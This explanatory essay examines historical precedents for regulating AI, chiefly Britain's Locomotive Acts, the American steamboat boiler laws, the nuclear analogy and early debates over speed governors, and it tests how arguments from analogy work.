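# Historical analogies for regulating AI: the automobile, dual-use research, and secrecy versus openness

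## What is compared, and how an argument from precedent works

In debates about technology policy, a historical analogy is an argument about how governments should handle a new technology, based on how they handled an earlier one. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) compare it to nuclear weapons, nuclear power, biology, cryptography, aviation, the internet and the car.

People draw two opposite lessons from the history of the car. The first is that early law stifled a new industry. In this account, a British act of 1865 required a person to walk with a red flag ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and Britain lost its early lead to France, Germany and the United States. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses the flag as a classic example of precaution. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat,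 and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, uses the same act to argue against a Californian bill on AI safety and warns lawmakers against the "proverbial man with a red flag".

The second lesson is that regulation made driving safe. Michael Birtwistle, who works on law and policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues in *The government must move more quickly on AI regulation* that nobody would design new cars without road safety laws and that AI should be held to no lower a standard.

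The two camps disagree less about the facts than one might expect. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, which opposes precaution, grants that bumpers, seat belts and back-up cameras made crashes rarer and milder. It then argues that such measures have limits because human drivers tire, drink and look away, while driverless cars do not. The camps' opposite lessons also concern different kinds of rules. The act of 1865 regulated how crews ran a vehicle on the road, whereas seat-belt rules regulate how factories build one.

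### Models, applications and weights

General-purpose AI means an AI model that can do many different tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers to improve the outputs. These numbers, often many billions of them, are called the weights, and whoever has them can run the model. An application is a product or service that somebody builds on a model for a particular purpose, such as tutoring or screening job applicants. One model can support thousands of applications. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can copy, run and alter it. Otherwise users reach it through servers that the developer or a partner controls.

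These layers have already produced one dispute about cars, at an October 2025 hearing of the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). Experts had told Baroness Kennedy that nobody can assign responsibility for AI when one person writes an algorithm, another adapts it and a company buys the result. She answered that Ford was not very different, because somebody designs the engine, the owners may know nothing about engineering, and the law holds whoever profits responsible. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, replied that AI differs because nobody can explain explicitly how some of these systems reach their answers, so apportioning responsibility needs a new framework. His point concerns proving fault, whereas hers was about who should answer for the loss, and a legislature can assign that to the seller without anyone examining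 how the system works.

### Where law can act

Arguments about "regulation" often run together rules that work in quite different ways.

| Kind of rule | What it does | Example from the road |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids the tool, or forbids it for some purpose | A city closes its centre to private cars |
| Access rule | Limits who may hold or use the tool | The driving licence |
| Capability limit | Caps what the tool is able to do | A device that holds a car below a set speed |
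| Product standard | Sets how makers must build the tool, or how it must perform, before or while they sell it | Seat belts in every new car |
| Conduct rule | Punishes a harmful act, whatever tool the person used | Reckless killing is a crime, with a car or without |
| Liability | Makes someone pay for harm afterwards | A carmaker compensates the victims of faulty brakes |
| Information rule | Governs what knowledge people may publish or share | Almost none: anyone may publish how an engine works |

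Several of these can apply to a single death. If a drunk driver kills a pedestrian, a court punishes the driver, the state withdraws the licence, an insurer pays the family, and a legislature may later require a lock that keeps a drunk person from starting the engine.

AI laws and proposals also fall in different parts of the table. According to *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), the European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four classes of risk, from those it bans completely to those it leaves unregulated. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act also has special rules for the most powerful general-purpose systems, so it covers both applications and models. California's S.B. 1047, which *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* criticises, would have applied to models. It would have required risk assessments and a means of full shutdown,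 which makes it a product standard. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Sharma proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products, which is an access rule applied to makers instead of users.

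Liability is the least settled issue. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls software liability poorly defined in American law and cites the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in the United States. The car's software had failed to classify the victim as a pedestrian crossing the street. Prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel but not Uber, the company responsible for the car.

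The bottom row of the table shows a limit of the car as a precedent. The history of the car offers almost no guidance on whether a developer may publish a model's weights, because that is a question about information. For that question, people turn to nuclear physics, cryptography and computer security.

### The form of the argument

An argument from precedent has a simple skeleton:

1. The earlier case, called the source, had features F and outcome O.
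2. The new case, called the target, also has F.
3. So O is likely in the target.

The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for telling good analogical inferences from bad ones. Philosophers instead offer a vocabulary and some tests.

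The vocabulary comes from John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who built on his work in 1966. The positive analogy is the set of features that the source and target are known to share, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of known features of the source whose counterparts in the target, if any, are still unknown. It always includes the outcome in dispute. Hesse wrote the two cases in parallel columns, with likenesses running horizontally between the columns and connections running vertically between the features of a single case.

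Counting the horizontal likenesses is not a reliable way to judge an analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that the other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These likenesses were real but had little to do with life. A likeness can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to look for life on Mars. Mars today is more like those lakes than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the early planet is the better candidate because cold hinders life.

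Hesse therefore required the vertical connections, which link the shared features to the outcome, to be causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, only that they occurred together, but his inference was still reasonable.

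Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps Hesse's insight but loosens the condition. The source must show a clear connection between F and O, whether causal, statistical or otherwise, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. For policy the connection will nearly always be causal, so F must have produced O. The connection also determines which differences matter. A disanalogy, or difference that weakens the inference, is critical when it removes something the connection depended on. For example, AI has no wheels, but that difference is not an objection to comparing it with the automobile. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements look alike.

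Anyone who draws an analogy takes a position on causes, often without noticing. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) gives an example from foreign policy. Anyone who compares Ukraine today with Czechoslovakia in 1938 treats the differences as unimportant, including the fact that Russia has nuclear weapons and Nazi Germany did not.

According to Farnam Street's *Lessons of the Past* (2010), the historian Ernest May found that American policymakers tended to seize the first analogy that came to mind and ignore the differences, which kept them about one generation behind. May and his Harvard colleague Richard Neustadt wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986), a set of exercises for officials. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the main exercise. Before discussing what to do, the group lists what it knows, what is unclear and what it presumes. When someone offers an analogy,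 the group lists likenesses and differences, and keeps talking if it has fewer than three of each. The group also asks what new evidence would change a presumption.

President Kennedy's advisers did something close to this during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, before the method existed. They took seriously the likeness between a surprise strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor, which helped turn Kennedy against a sudden air attack, and they dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade as less instructive. The exercise is useful mainly because it slows people down. It doesn't separate important likenesses from trivial ones, so it should be used together with Bartha's question.

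### The red flag, tested

Like AI now, steam carriages in 1865 were new, frightened people, and were not well understood by legislators. The differences are also obvious. A carriage is a heavy object that does one job in plain sight, while a model is a file that does many. The 1865 act governed crews on the road, while S.B. 1047 covered developers.

The usual account of what held back British motoring blames the speed cap, which was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Speed, as the AEI post observes, was the car's main known benefit, and a car limited to walking pace offered buyers little that a horse did not. Novelty and fear may explain why Parliament passed the cap, but on this account they did not stall motoring by themselves. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether a proposed rule would take away what customers pay for. A ban on a whole class of systems would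 do that. Risk assessments and a shutdown switch would add cost and delay, but the history of the flag law doesn't show how much.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* also offers a second, better connection, which is that lawmakers fixed a definition and the technology then changed. Parliament wrote the act for traction engines of up to fourteen tons, but it later applied to motor cars of about one ton. S.B. 1047 plainly had a fixed definition too. It covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. One projection put the price of such a training run at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029, and the bill gave the responsible agency no power to lower the dollar figure.

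The analogy holds here, but the outcomes are opposite. The act came to cover vehicles that its drafters had not feared, while the bill would have covered fewer and fewer of the models that its drafters feared. The precedent supports a rule whose definitions can be changed, but it does not support having fewer rules.

The friendlier lesson needs to be examined in the same way. Engineers can test a seat belt in a crash, and officials can measure its effect by counting deaths. It is not yet known whether any requirement on a general-purpose model works like that, so this remains part of the neutral analogy. Driving licences are a poor model even for driverless cars, since Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that nobody can license an automated vehicle in the way a state licenses a human driver.

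The outcome also needs careful wording, because even if regulation made driving much safer, the car would still be a precedent for living with a great deal of harm. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, reports 39,254 road deaths in the United States in 2024. He also recalls that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked first-year law students whether they would accept a gift from a malevolent god that would make life more pleasant in exchange for a thousand young lives a year. Nearly all refused, and Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car.

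### What the nuclear analogy does for those who use it

The fullest study of how writers on AI use a precedent is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work, and followed up reference lists. The search found 43 works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that barely engage with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendations, or only propose extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

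The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** These works study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for international control after 1945, as a picture of a technology that people foresee and do not yet have.
- **Security and strategy.** One proposal recasts mutual assured destruction as "mutual assured AI malfunction": each power could attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, and the threat would deter a bid for dominance.
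- **International institutions and agreements.** The favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and most of the authors who discuss it also stress how badly it fits.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This newest group looks at nuclear plant safety, regulators, liability law and incident reporting.

Hatz lists the well-known objections to the nuclear comparison: AI is software, it changes fast, private companies lead it, outsiders can hardly verify what a developer is doing, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Some critics think the analogy is harmful. The AI researcher Stella Biderman, quoted in Nerlich (2024), holds that it misleads policymakers because rules on the nuclear model would not stop people from building powerful AI and would shield technology companies from competition.

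Hatz answers that many authors use the analogy for purposes other than copying a policy, and that these uses remain valid even when the cases differ greatly. The first is to borrow vocabulary. One group of modellers combined the security dilemma of arms races with the economics of patent races and found that investment in safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The second is to warn. On one reading, the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance; an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead may fail the same way. The third is to widen the range of options. Statesmen once seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international monopoly, so comparable ideas for AI computing deserve consideration.

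This is persuasive for two of the three, vocabulary and widened options. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones, which are judged by their usefulness, and these two uses are conceptual. A warning is a prediction, so the lesson of the Baruch Plan carries over only if a rival's suspicion caused the plan to fail and a similar suspicion is at work today. Even a warning drawn from a difference, such as the claim that IAEA-style inspection cannot work on software, depends on knowing why inspection worked on uranium. Hatz's sample also consists of writers who had already set out to learn from nuclear history, so it can show how they use the analogy but not whether anyone made better policy because of it.

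### Fifty-five likenesses

Matthijs Maas surveyed analogies more broadly in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published in 2023. He collected 55 analogies for AI and grouped them by what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what side effects it has. He also listed the policy concerns that each analogy highlights. If AI is seen as a product, product safety law seems to fit, though it does not cover risks that arise during development. If AI is seen as a field of science, openness seems natural and secrecy suspect. If it is seen as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, discussion focuses on races between states and proliferation. The list does not include the car. The closest entry is the internal combustion engine, which is grouped with fire and electricity as a generally enabling technology and draws attention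 to economic growth and inequality.

The choice of comparison shifts opinion, within limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. Law and order was still the more popular response in both groups, but by a smaller margin in the "virus" group. The Strategist reports a study in which historical analogies shifted support for a foreign policy action by about 7 percent. Maas suggests asking of any analogy which features it emphasises, which it hides, what other comparison could have been used, and what each implies for regulation. He does not look for the correct metaphor.

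### Standing weaknesses

There are so many comparisons available that anyone can choose one that fits their conclusion. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* calls it a "key lesson of history" that effective rules address a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* concludes from the American food and drug law of 1906 that makers should demonstrate safety before harm occurs, and from the red flag law that clamping down too early does damage. Both lessons may be sound, but then the choice between them for a given AI bill has to rest on something other than history. CSIS concedes that earlier technology regulation includes as many failures as successes, so either side can find examples.

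Most precedents are also single cases. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early attempts to control the atomic bomb, name their sample of one as a limitation of their work. In a single case, every feature occurs alongside the outcome, so we can't tell from the record which one caused it.

We also cannot observe what would otherwise have happened, a limit that Toby Ord raises in his study of the Manhattan Project. The red flag acts show how much an argument from precedent can depend on this. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* states in a footnote that proving the acts made Britain lose its lead is beyond its scope, and that its argument requires only that people have long believed they did. Germany had Benz and Daimler, so Britain might have lost its lead even without the acts, and nobody can rerun the 1880s to check.

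Some writers conclude that drawing analogies for AI is unsafe. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) calls modern AI a fundamentally new concept, too poorly understood for confident analogies. Poor understanding of AI does weaken any analogy, but it also weakens every other forecast of what a rule will do. The historian Robert Crowcroft, whom Donato quotes, calls the past "our sole repository for information about what works and what does not".

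## Early restriction: the British Locomotive Acts and the American steamboat laws

Parliament wrote the Locomotive Acts for steam-powered farm machinery, two decades before anyone built a practical motor car. By 1860 almost every self-propelled vehicle on a British road was a traction engine, a heavy steam engine on wheels that contractors drove from farm to farm to haul wagons or work a plough. Parliament first regulated these engines in 1861 and changed the rules three times over the next thirty-five years. People who cite "the red flag law" usually treat the different versions as one law.

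| Act | Speed limit | Crew | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 mph, 5 in towns | Two people | The Home Secretary could restrict engines in any district; engines above 12 tons and 7 feet wide needed special leave |
| 1865 | 4 mph, 2 in towns | Three people, one walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag | Engines of up to 14 tons and 9 feet wide; no whistle; two lamps at night |
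| 1878 | As in 1865 | Three people, one walking at least 20 yards ahead without a flag | Counties could license engines and make byelaws |
| 1896, for vehicles under 3 tons | 14 mph, or less if the government chose | No walker | No smoke or visible vapour; a bell; a lamp at night |

### Who asked for the Acts

The Act of 1861 was largely permissive. It cut the tolls on steam vehicles to the level for horse-drawn traffic, and Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, reports that the number of road steamers then grew faster. But the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, also used his power under the Act to restrict engines. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he told the Commons in April 1865 that he had never banned them outright but had confined them to the night in several districts, generally from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven in the morning. Residents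 were pleased, but farmers complained because the engines had to keep moving between farms, and Grey thought their complaint was reasonable.

The 1865 bill came from farming interests. Hansard records that three members introduced it "for agricultural and other purposes". In Hansard's *Second Reading*, the Earl of Hardwicke told the Lords that local authorities had appealed to the Home Secretary so often that they had almost stopped a valuable means of haulage. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and farms five miles apart, said he would have to give up the engines if he could move them only between midnight and six. The bill replaced the Home Secretary's power with lower speed limits and a larger required crew.

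The bill's opponents thought it too lax. The Earl of Carnarvon said it would reduce safety, and a Mr Greenwood tried to block it at its last stage in the Commons because, according to Hansard, he expected engines on every kind of road to do great damage.

The popular account instead attributes the Act to intense lobbying by the railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages. Marsden (2015) makes this claim in a newspaper column, *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, and Keith Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* repeats it, citing Marsden. The members who carried the bill argued on behalf of farms, but debates do not show what lobbyists did in private, and the railway and carriage interests may have helped to push the speed limit down.

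Parliament spent much of the debate on the man who would walk ahead of the locomotive. The Commons voted that he should walk "not more" than sixty yards ahead, and Carnarvon pointed out that five yards would then satisfy the law. The final Act required "not less" than sixty. Carnarvon also described the man signalling with his hand, so the flag seems to have been added late.

Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, after thirteen years. Hansard records a member telling the Commons in 1877 that the flag was useless and that a committee had heard evidence of it frightening horses. Montgomery's *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths* explains that the requirement's survival until 1896 is a myth, which Lindsey and AEI both repeat. The first motor vehicle on British roads was a Benz three-wheeler imported in 1888, according to the Buchanan Report's *The growth of motor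 traffic* (1963). National law by then required a licence and a person to walk ahead of the vehicle, and set a limit of four miles an hour, though some counties kept the flag through byelaws.

That law still made motoring nearly pointless. In October 1895 police in Farnham stopped a petrol car that weighed about 250 kilograms. The law treated the car like a fourteen-ton engine, and magistrates fined its owner, John Henry Knight, for using a locomotive without a licence.

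The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* solved this by creating a new class, the "light locomotive". A vehicle qualified if it weighed under three tons empty, pulled no more than one other vehicle and gave off no smoke or visible vapour in normal running. The law treated these vehicles as carriages and exempted them from the older Acts, which still applied to heavy engines.

### The argument against early regulation

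People who use the flag as a warning about AI rely on an argument with four steps:

1. The law was premature, because Parliament acted before it knew what powered road vehicles would become.
2. The law held back the British car industry.
3. That loss was greater than the harm the law prevented.
4. A law on AI passed now would do the same.

Traction engines had already been on the roads for years when Parliament restricted them in 1865, and Grey knew of fatal accidents. He issued his orders after complaints from residents, which magistrates had backed and chief constables had investigated. AEI argues that regulators guard against dangers they already know and miss the ones a new technology brings. In 1865, though, the known dangers came from the traction engines themselves.

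The law was premature only for the car, which it covered because its definition included vehicles "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power". Parliament was slow to correct the definition and did not exempt cars until 1896, ten years after Benz's first practical car.

The Act may also have held back lighter steam vehicles that might have developed into cars. The Earl of Caithness told the Lords that he had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats without frightening a single horse, and at four miles an hour nobody would take such a trip. However, the passenger steam carriages of the 1830s had all but disappeared by 1860, before any of these Acts.

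The claim about the car industry is more contested than the people who cite it suggest. Lindsey does not try to prove it. Foreman-Peck (2019) partly supports it in *An American and European Technological Difference*, writing that first safety legislation and then patents held back the early British industry, and that French imports took much of the market. Nicholson (1982) writes in *The Birth of a Giant, 1862–93* that by 1890 France had the beginnings of an industry, while few people in Britain saw any future for the car.

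According to Foreman-Peck, German officials thought the railways were good enough and restricted road vehicles too. Berlin had only 24 registered private motor vehicles in 1900, and the council in Mainz refused to let a large company run motor cabs. Yet Benz, a German firm, had been the world's largest maker of petrol cars and still built 600 in 1900, because it could sell across western Europe. By then De Dion-Bouton in France was making 1,200 small cars a year and Panhard et Levassor more than 700. Foreman-Peck credits French success to good roads, exports to Britain and a law that did not prevent road testing.

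So a hostile home market does not by itself stop an industry. Germany is only a partial counterexample, because Benz's own city of Mannheim had quite a number of cars on its streets, which a two-mile-an-hour speed limit made impossible in British towns. The comparison does show that restriction in one country shifted the car's development elsewhere more than it slowed it.

Other causes also held back the car in Britain. The first manufacturing group, Harry Lawson's British Motor Syndicate, dates only from 1895. In 1900 John Scott Montagu, an early motorist, blamed unsound finance and company boards without practical motorists, according to Veteran Car Run's *An interesting read unsound finance*. He was scathing about Lawson, who had spent heavily on patents that proved nearly worthless. Some business historians give the Acts no weight and point instead to cheap coal, efficient steam engines,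 and engineers who cared more about craftsmanship than production methods. That probably goes too far, given what happened to Knight. The Buchanan Report estimates that the Acts kept the car from taking root "for a few years", which fits the dates better than a delay of a generation.

Nobody has shown that the loss exceeded the harm prevented. Lindsey says that the costs "far outweighed" the benefits but gives no figure for either. Members in 1865 mentioned fatal accidents without counting them, while one member reported that engines had run in the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident. The restrictions certainly hurt farmers. Caithness estimated that haulage by horse cost ten times as much as haulage by engine, and Lord Ancaster later told a Commons committee, in evidence reprinted in *Traction engine usage* (2021), that the law kept him from using his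 engines as much as he wished. But farmers in 1865 were choosing between a slow engine by day and a faster one at night, and their representatives preferred the slow one. The Act may therefore have left them better off than under the restriction to night hours.

Three features of the Locomotive Acts matter for the comparison with AI: the fixed definition and the limit that removed what buyers were paying for, both discussed above, and the lack of a quick way for Parliament to amend the Acts. An AI law without these features would need a different precedent.

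### Steamboats: what weak early law cost

The United States had the reverse experience with steamboats, which opened the Mississippi and its tributaries to trade but whose boilers blew up. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths across the country between 1816 and 1848. Alabama required inspections from 1826 and five other states followed, but *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel inside its own state.

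In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about sixty people. Congress passed no rules, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. The Institute's researchers worked from 1831 to 1836 and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. Few people on the rivers heard of this, because the Institute published the report only in its journal and in 500 separate copies.

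Congress acted after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed about 150 people. The law it passed that July required federal district judges to appoint inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe, but it did not define "safe" or prescribe a test. Inspectors depended for their income on the five dollars that the owner paid for each inspection, and the people who understood boilers best were often disqualified because they had a financial interest in boatbuilding. In liability suits, the law treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid.

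A second law came in August 1852, thirty-three days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson. The boat had two lifeboats for about 500 people, and at least seventy died. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. The rates that Langlois and colleagues calculated imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the figure of 700 either includes many deaths on other waters or is too high.

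The 1852 law required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which reveals a weak boiler without an explosion. Working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case, so that a crew in a hurry could not tie it down. The government paid the inspectors, who licensed engineers and pilots and could order changes at any time.

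Langlois and colleagues combined corrected lists of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled. Averages of their yearly rates give this picture for the western rivers:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1834–38, before the first law | 22.6 | 250 |
| 1839–43, after it | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1848–52, before the second law | 8.2 | 105 |
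| 1853–60, after it | 2.3 | 28 |

Both laws look effective here partly because travel had been growing safer since the 1820s. Once the researchers allowed for that trend, the age of the fleet and crowding, they found a large effect for the 1852 law but no detectable effect for the 1838 law. As a check, they repeated the analysis with other dates for the 1852 law. They found no effect with earlier dates and a weaker effect with later ones.

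They also estimated the explosion rate without the 1852 law. For 1853, the estimate was about 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles, compared with an actual rate of 2.2. By 1860, the estimate had fallen to 3.7, while the actual rate was 2.2. On these figures, the law improved safety several years sooner, and ordinary progress would have achieved much of the same improvement later.

Several improvements spread at about the same time. The most important was probably the "doctor pump", which fed water to the boiler while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents had also issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have saved more lives than federal rules. Their paper is a first draft with only eight years of data after the law, so it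 cannot fully separate the effects of research and rules. It does count against the idea that any early rule is better than none, because the weak law of 1838 had no visible effect.

Even inspectors with real powers failed when nobody supervised them. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. More than 1,700 probably died. Lindsey reports that the boat was grossly overloaded and that its badly patched boiler violated the 1852 law. In 1871 Congress put inspection under a central authority, set uniform qualifications for inspectors and let them limit the number of passengers. Lindsey writes that steamboat safety needed no further overhaul, but gives no accident figures after 1871.

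Expertise did not guarantee good rules either. Under the 1852 Act, the Treasury introduced a controversial safety device, the Evans patent safety guard. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) treats the guard as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, describes a "dilemma of control". People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its effects on society. By the time they see the effects, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Competition, long lead times and scale add to the difficulty. Collingridge assumes ignorance and recommends decisions that people can recognize as mistaken and cheaply reverse, rather than better forecasting.

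The Locomotive Acts fit the first half of the dilemma. Members of Parliament argued about timid horses, weak bridges and narrow lanes, and had no reason to picture a light private car. Britain had no large car industry in 1890 to resist new rules, but the law itself proved hard to change. Only Parliament could amend it, and a bill to do so lapsed in 1895 when the government fell.

Steamboats fit the second half less well than one might expect. Congress passed the stronger law in 1852, even though passenger travel on the western rivers had grown almost fourfold since 1838, which should have made the industry much harder to regulate. The new equipment could be fitted to existing boats, and many western owners wanted public money to pay for inspection. They also supported licences for engineers, possibly because licensing relieved them of some of the cost of training. The harm had been plain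 since the 1820s, but in 1838 Congress lacked a working test and people who could apply it. Waiting helped only because researchers and engineers used the time to learn how boilers failed.

The timing of a law therefore matters less than whether lawmakers understand how the harm happens. Grey's critics in 1865 thought they knew what frightened horses, but their remedy frightened the horses more. Congress knew in 1838 that boilers killed people, but the inspectors hired under its law could not tell a good boiler from a bad one.

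The same point applies to what a law regulates. The American laws covered steam-powered vessels, and steam pressure caused the deaths. The British definition of 1865 covered vehicles not powered by animals, although members of Parliament were worried about weight, width, noise and smoke. The 1896 Act replaced it with a weight limit and a ban on visible vapour, which were much closer to the complaints. Lindsey makes a related criticism of California's S.B. 1047, that its thresholds did not measure what a model could do.

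Lindsey also faults that bill for leaving technical details to an agency, as the 1838 law left them to inspectors, and asks for both precise and flexible statutes. These demands are in tension, but the 1852 law met both fairly well by fixing the pressure test in the statute and letting inspectors order other changes as they saw fit. The 1896 Act let the Local Government Board, which supervised local councils, lower the new speed limit by regulation but not raise it. The Board soon cut the limit to twelve miles an hour, and raising it to twenty took another Act of Parliament in 1903.

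## Punishing the driver or limiting the car: a century of speed governors

A British Act of 1903 raised the speed limit to twenty miles an hour and introduced number plates and driving licences. A government that wants slower traffic can fine speeders (a conduct rule), license drivers (an access rule) or cap the car's speed (a capability limit). Britain and the United States adopted fines and licences early and rejected speed caps before anyone had tried them on ordinary motorists. Several governments have now returned to speed caps, mostly for a small group of drivers.

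### Rules for drivers

The UK's *Motor Car Act 1903* made it an offence to drive recklessly or negligently, or at a speed dangerous for the road and its traffic. This applied alongside the fixed speed limit, so a driver could break the law at ten miles an hour in a crowded street.

Few rules limited who could drive. A council had to license any resident aged seventeen or over who paid five shillings, unless a court had disqualified the applicant, and nobody had to pass a test. Fourteen-year-olds could get a licence for a motor cycle. Licensing therefore did little to keep bad drivers off the road before they committed an offence. Licences and number plates mainly helped the police identify drivers and allowed courts to punish offenders by suspending their licences, though not for a first or second offence of speeding alone.

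Many motorists ignored the limit. In Hansard's *The Motor Act* (1908), the MP Cathcart Wason complained that "persons in high stations" openly broke the law, and asked whether the Act should lapse. John Burns, the minister responsible, replied that the speed limit, number plates and licences would lapse too. Police relied on speed traps, which motorists resented. Harold Cox, another MP, suggested that plain-clothes officers drive at the legal limit and arrest anyone who overtook them, but Burns thought this too expensive.

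Some drivers could not tell how fast they were going. In 1906 an MP pointed out that motor omnibuses had no speed indicators. According to Hansard, Burns answered that the Royal Commission on Motor Cars had just declined to recommend making them compulsory. The Spectator (1906) reported that the Commission wanted to abolish the general speed limit but keep a limit of twelve miles an hour for towns, villages and dangerous places.

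American limits were lower still. The historian Peter Norton (2007) found in *Street Rivals* that the median state limit for cities in 1906 was ten miles an hour. Indiana's was eight, and by 1919 the state had raised it only to ten. Like the Locomotive Acts, these limits took away most of a car's advantage over a horse, but police could hardly enforce them, so they held the car back much less.

### The proposal of 1908

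On 13 July 1908 Cox asked Burns to consider requiring every car to have a sealed device that would shut off the engine and apply the brake at the legal speed limit. According to Hansard, Burns answered that the Royal Commission had considered and rejected compulsory mechanical limits. The engineering was difficult, the devices would be expensive, and drivers might tamper with them.

A week later the two MPs tried a simpler version. Wason wanted the government to warn manufacturers that after a certain date it would stop registering cars that could exceed twenty miles an hour. Cox proposed banning from public roads any car that could exceed fifteen on level ground, because fast cars raised dust and broke up the road surface. Burns cited the Commission again. A third member mentioned an automatic governor that could hold a car to any chosen speed. According to Hansard, Burns replied that as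 an engineer he knew "how governors can be tampered with".

Tampering was a stronger objection to the sealed device than to the ban on fast cars, because an owner can break a seal in a shed, while making a car go faster than its engine and gears allow takes far more work. But under the ban, a car built to stay below fifteen could not go faster even on an empty road where speed endangered nobody.

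The government made little effort to find out whether the devices worked. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, told the Commons on 21 July that the London police had already examined several of them, but he had authority only over licensed public carriages in the capital and did not say what the police had concluded. Six days later Burns said that nobody had drawn his attention to any such invention and offered to have one examined if somebody submitted it, according to Hansard. Meanwhile he was tightening the rules on how people drove. He had received sixty-nine requests from local authorities for lower speed limits, including one for two miles an hour, and had granted most of them.

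### Cincinnati votes on governors

The idea came closer to becoming law in the United States, where traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 people in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Norton shows that most city people at first blamed the driver, because they thought of streets as places where people walked and children played. Judges usually upheld a pedestrian's right to the roadway, and juries tended to make the car's owner pay regardless of who was at fault.

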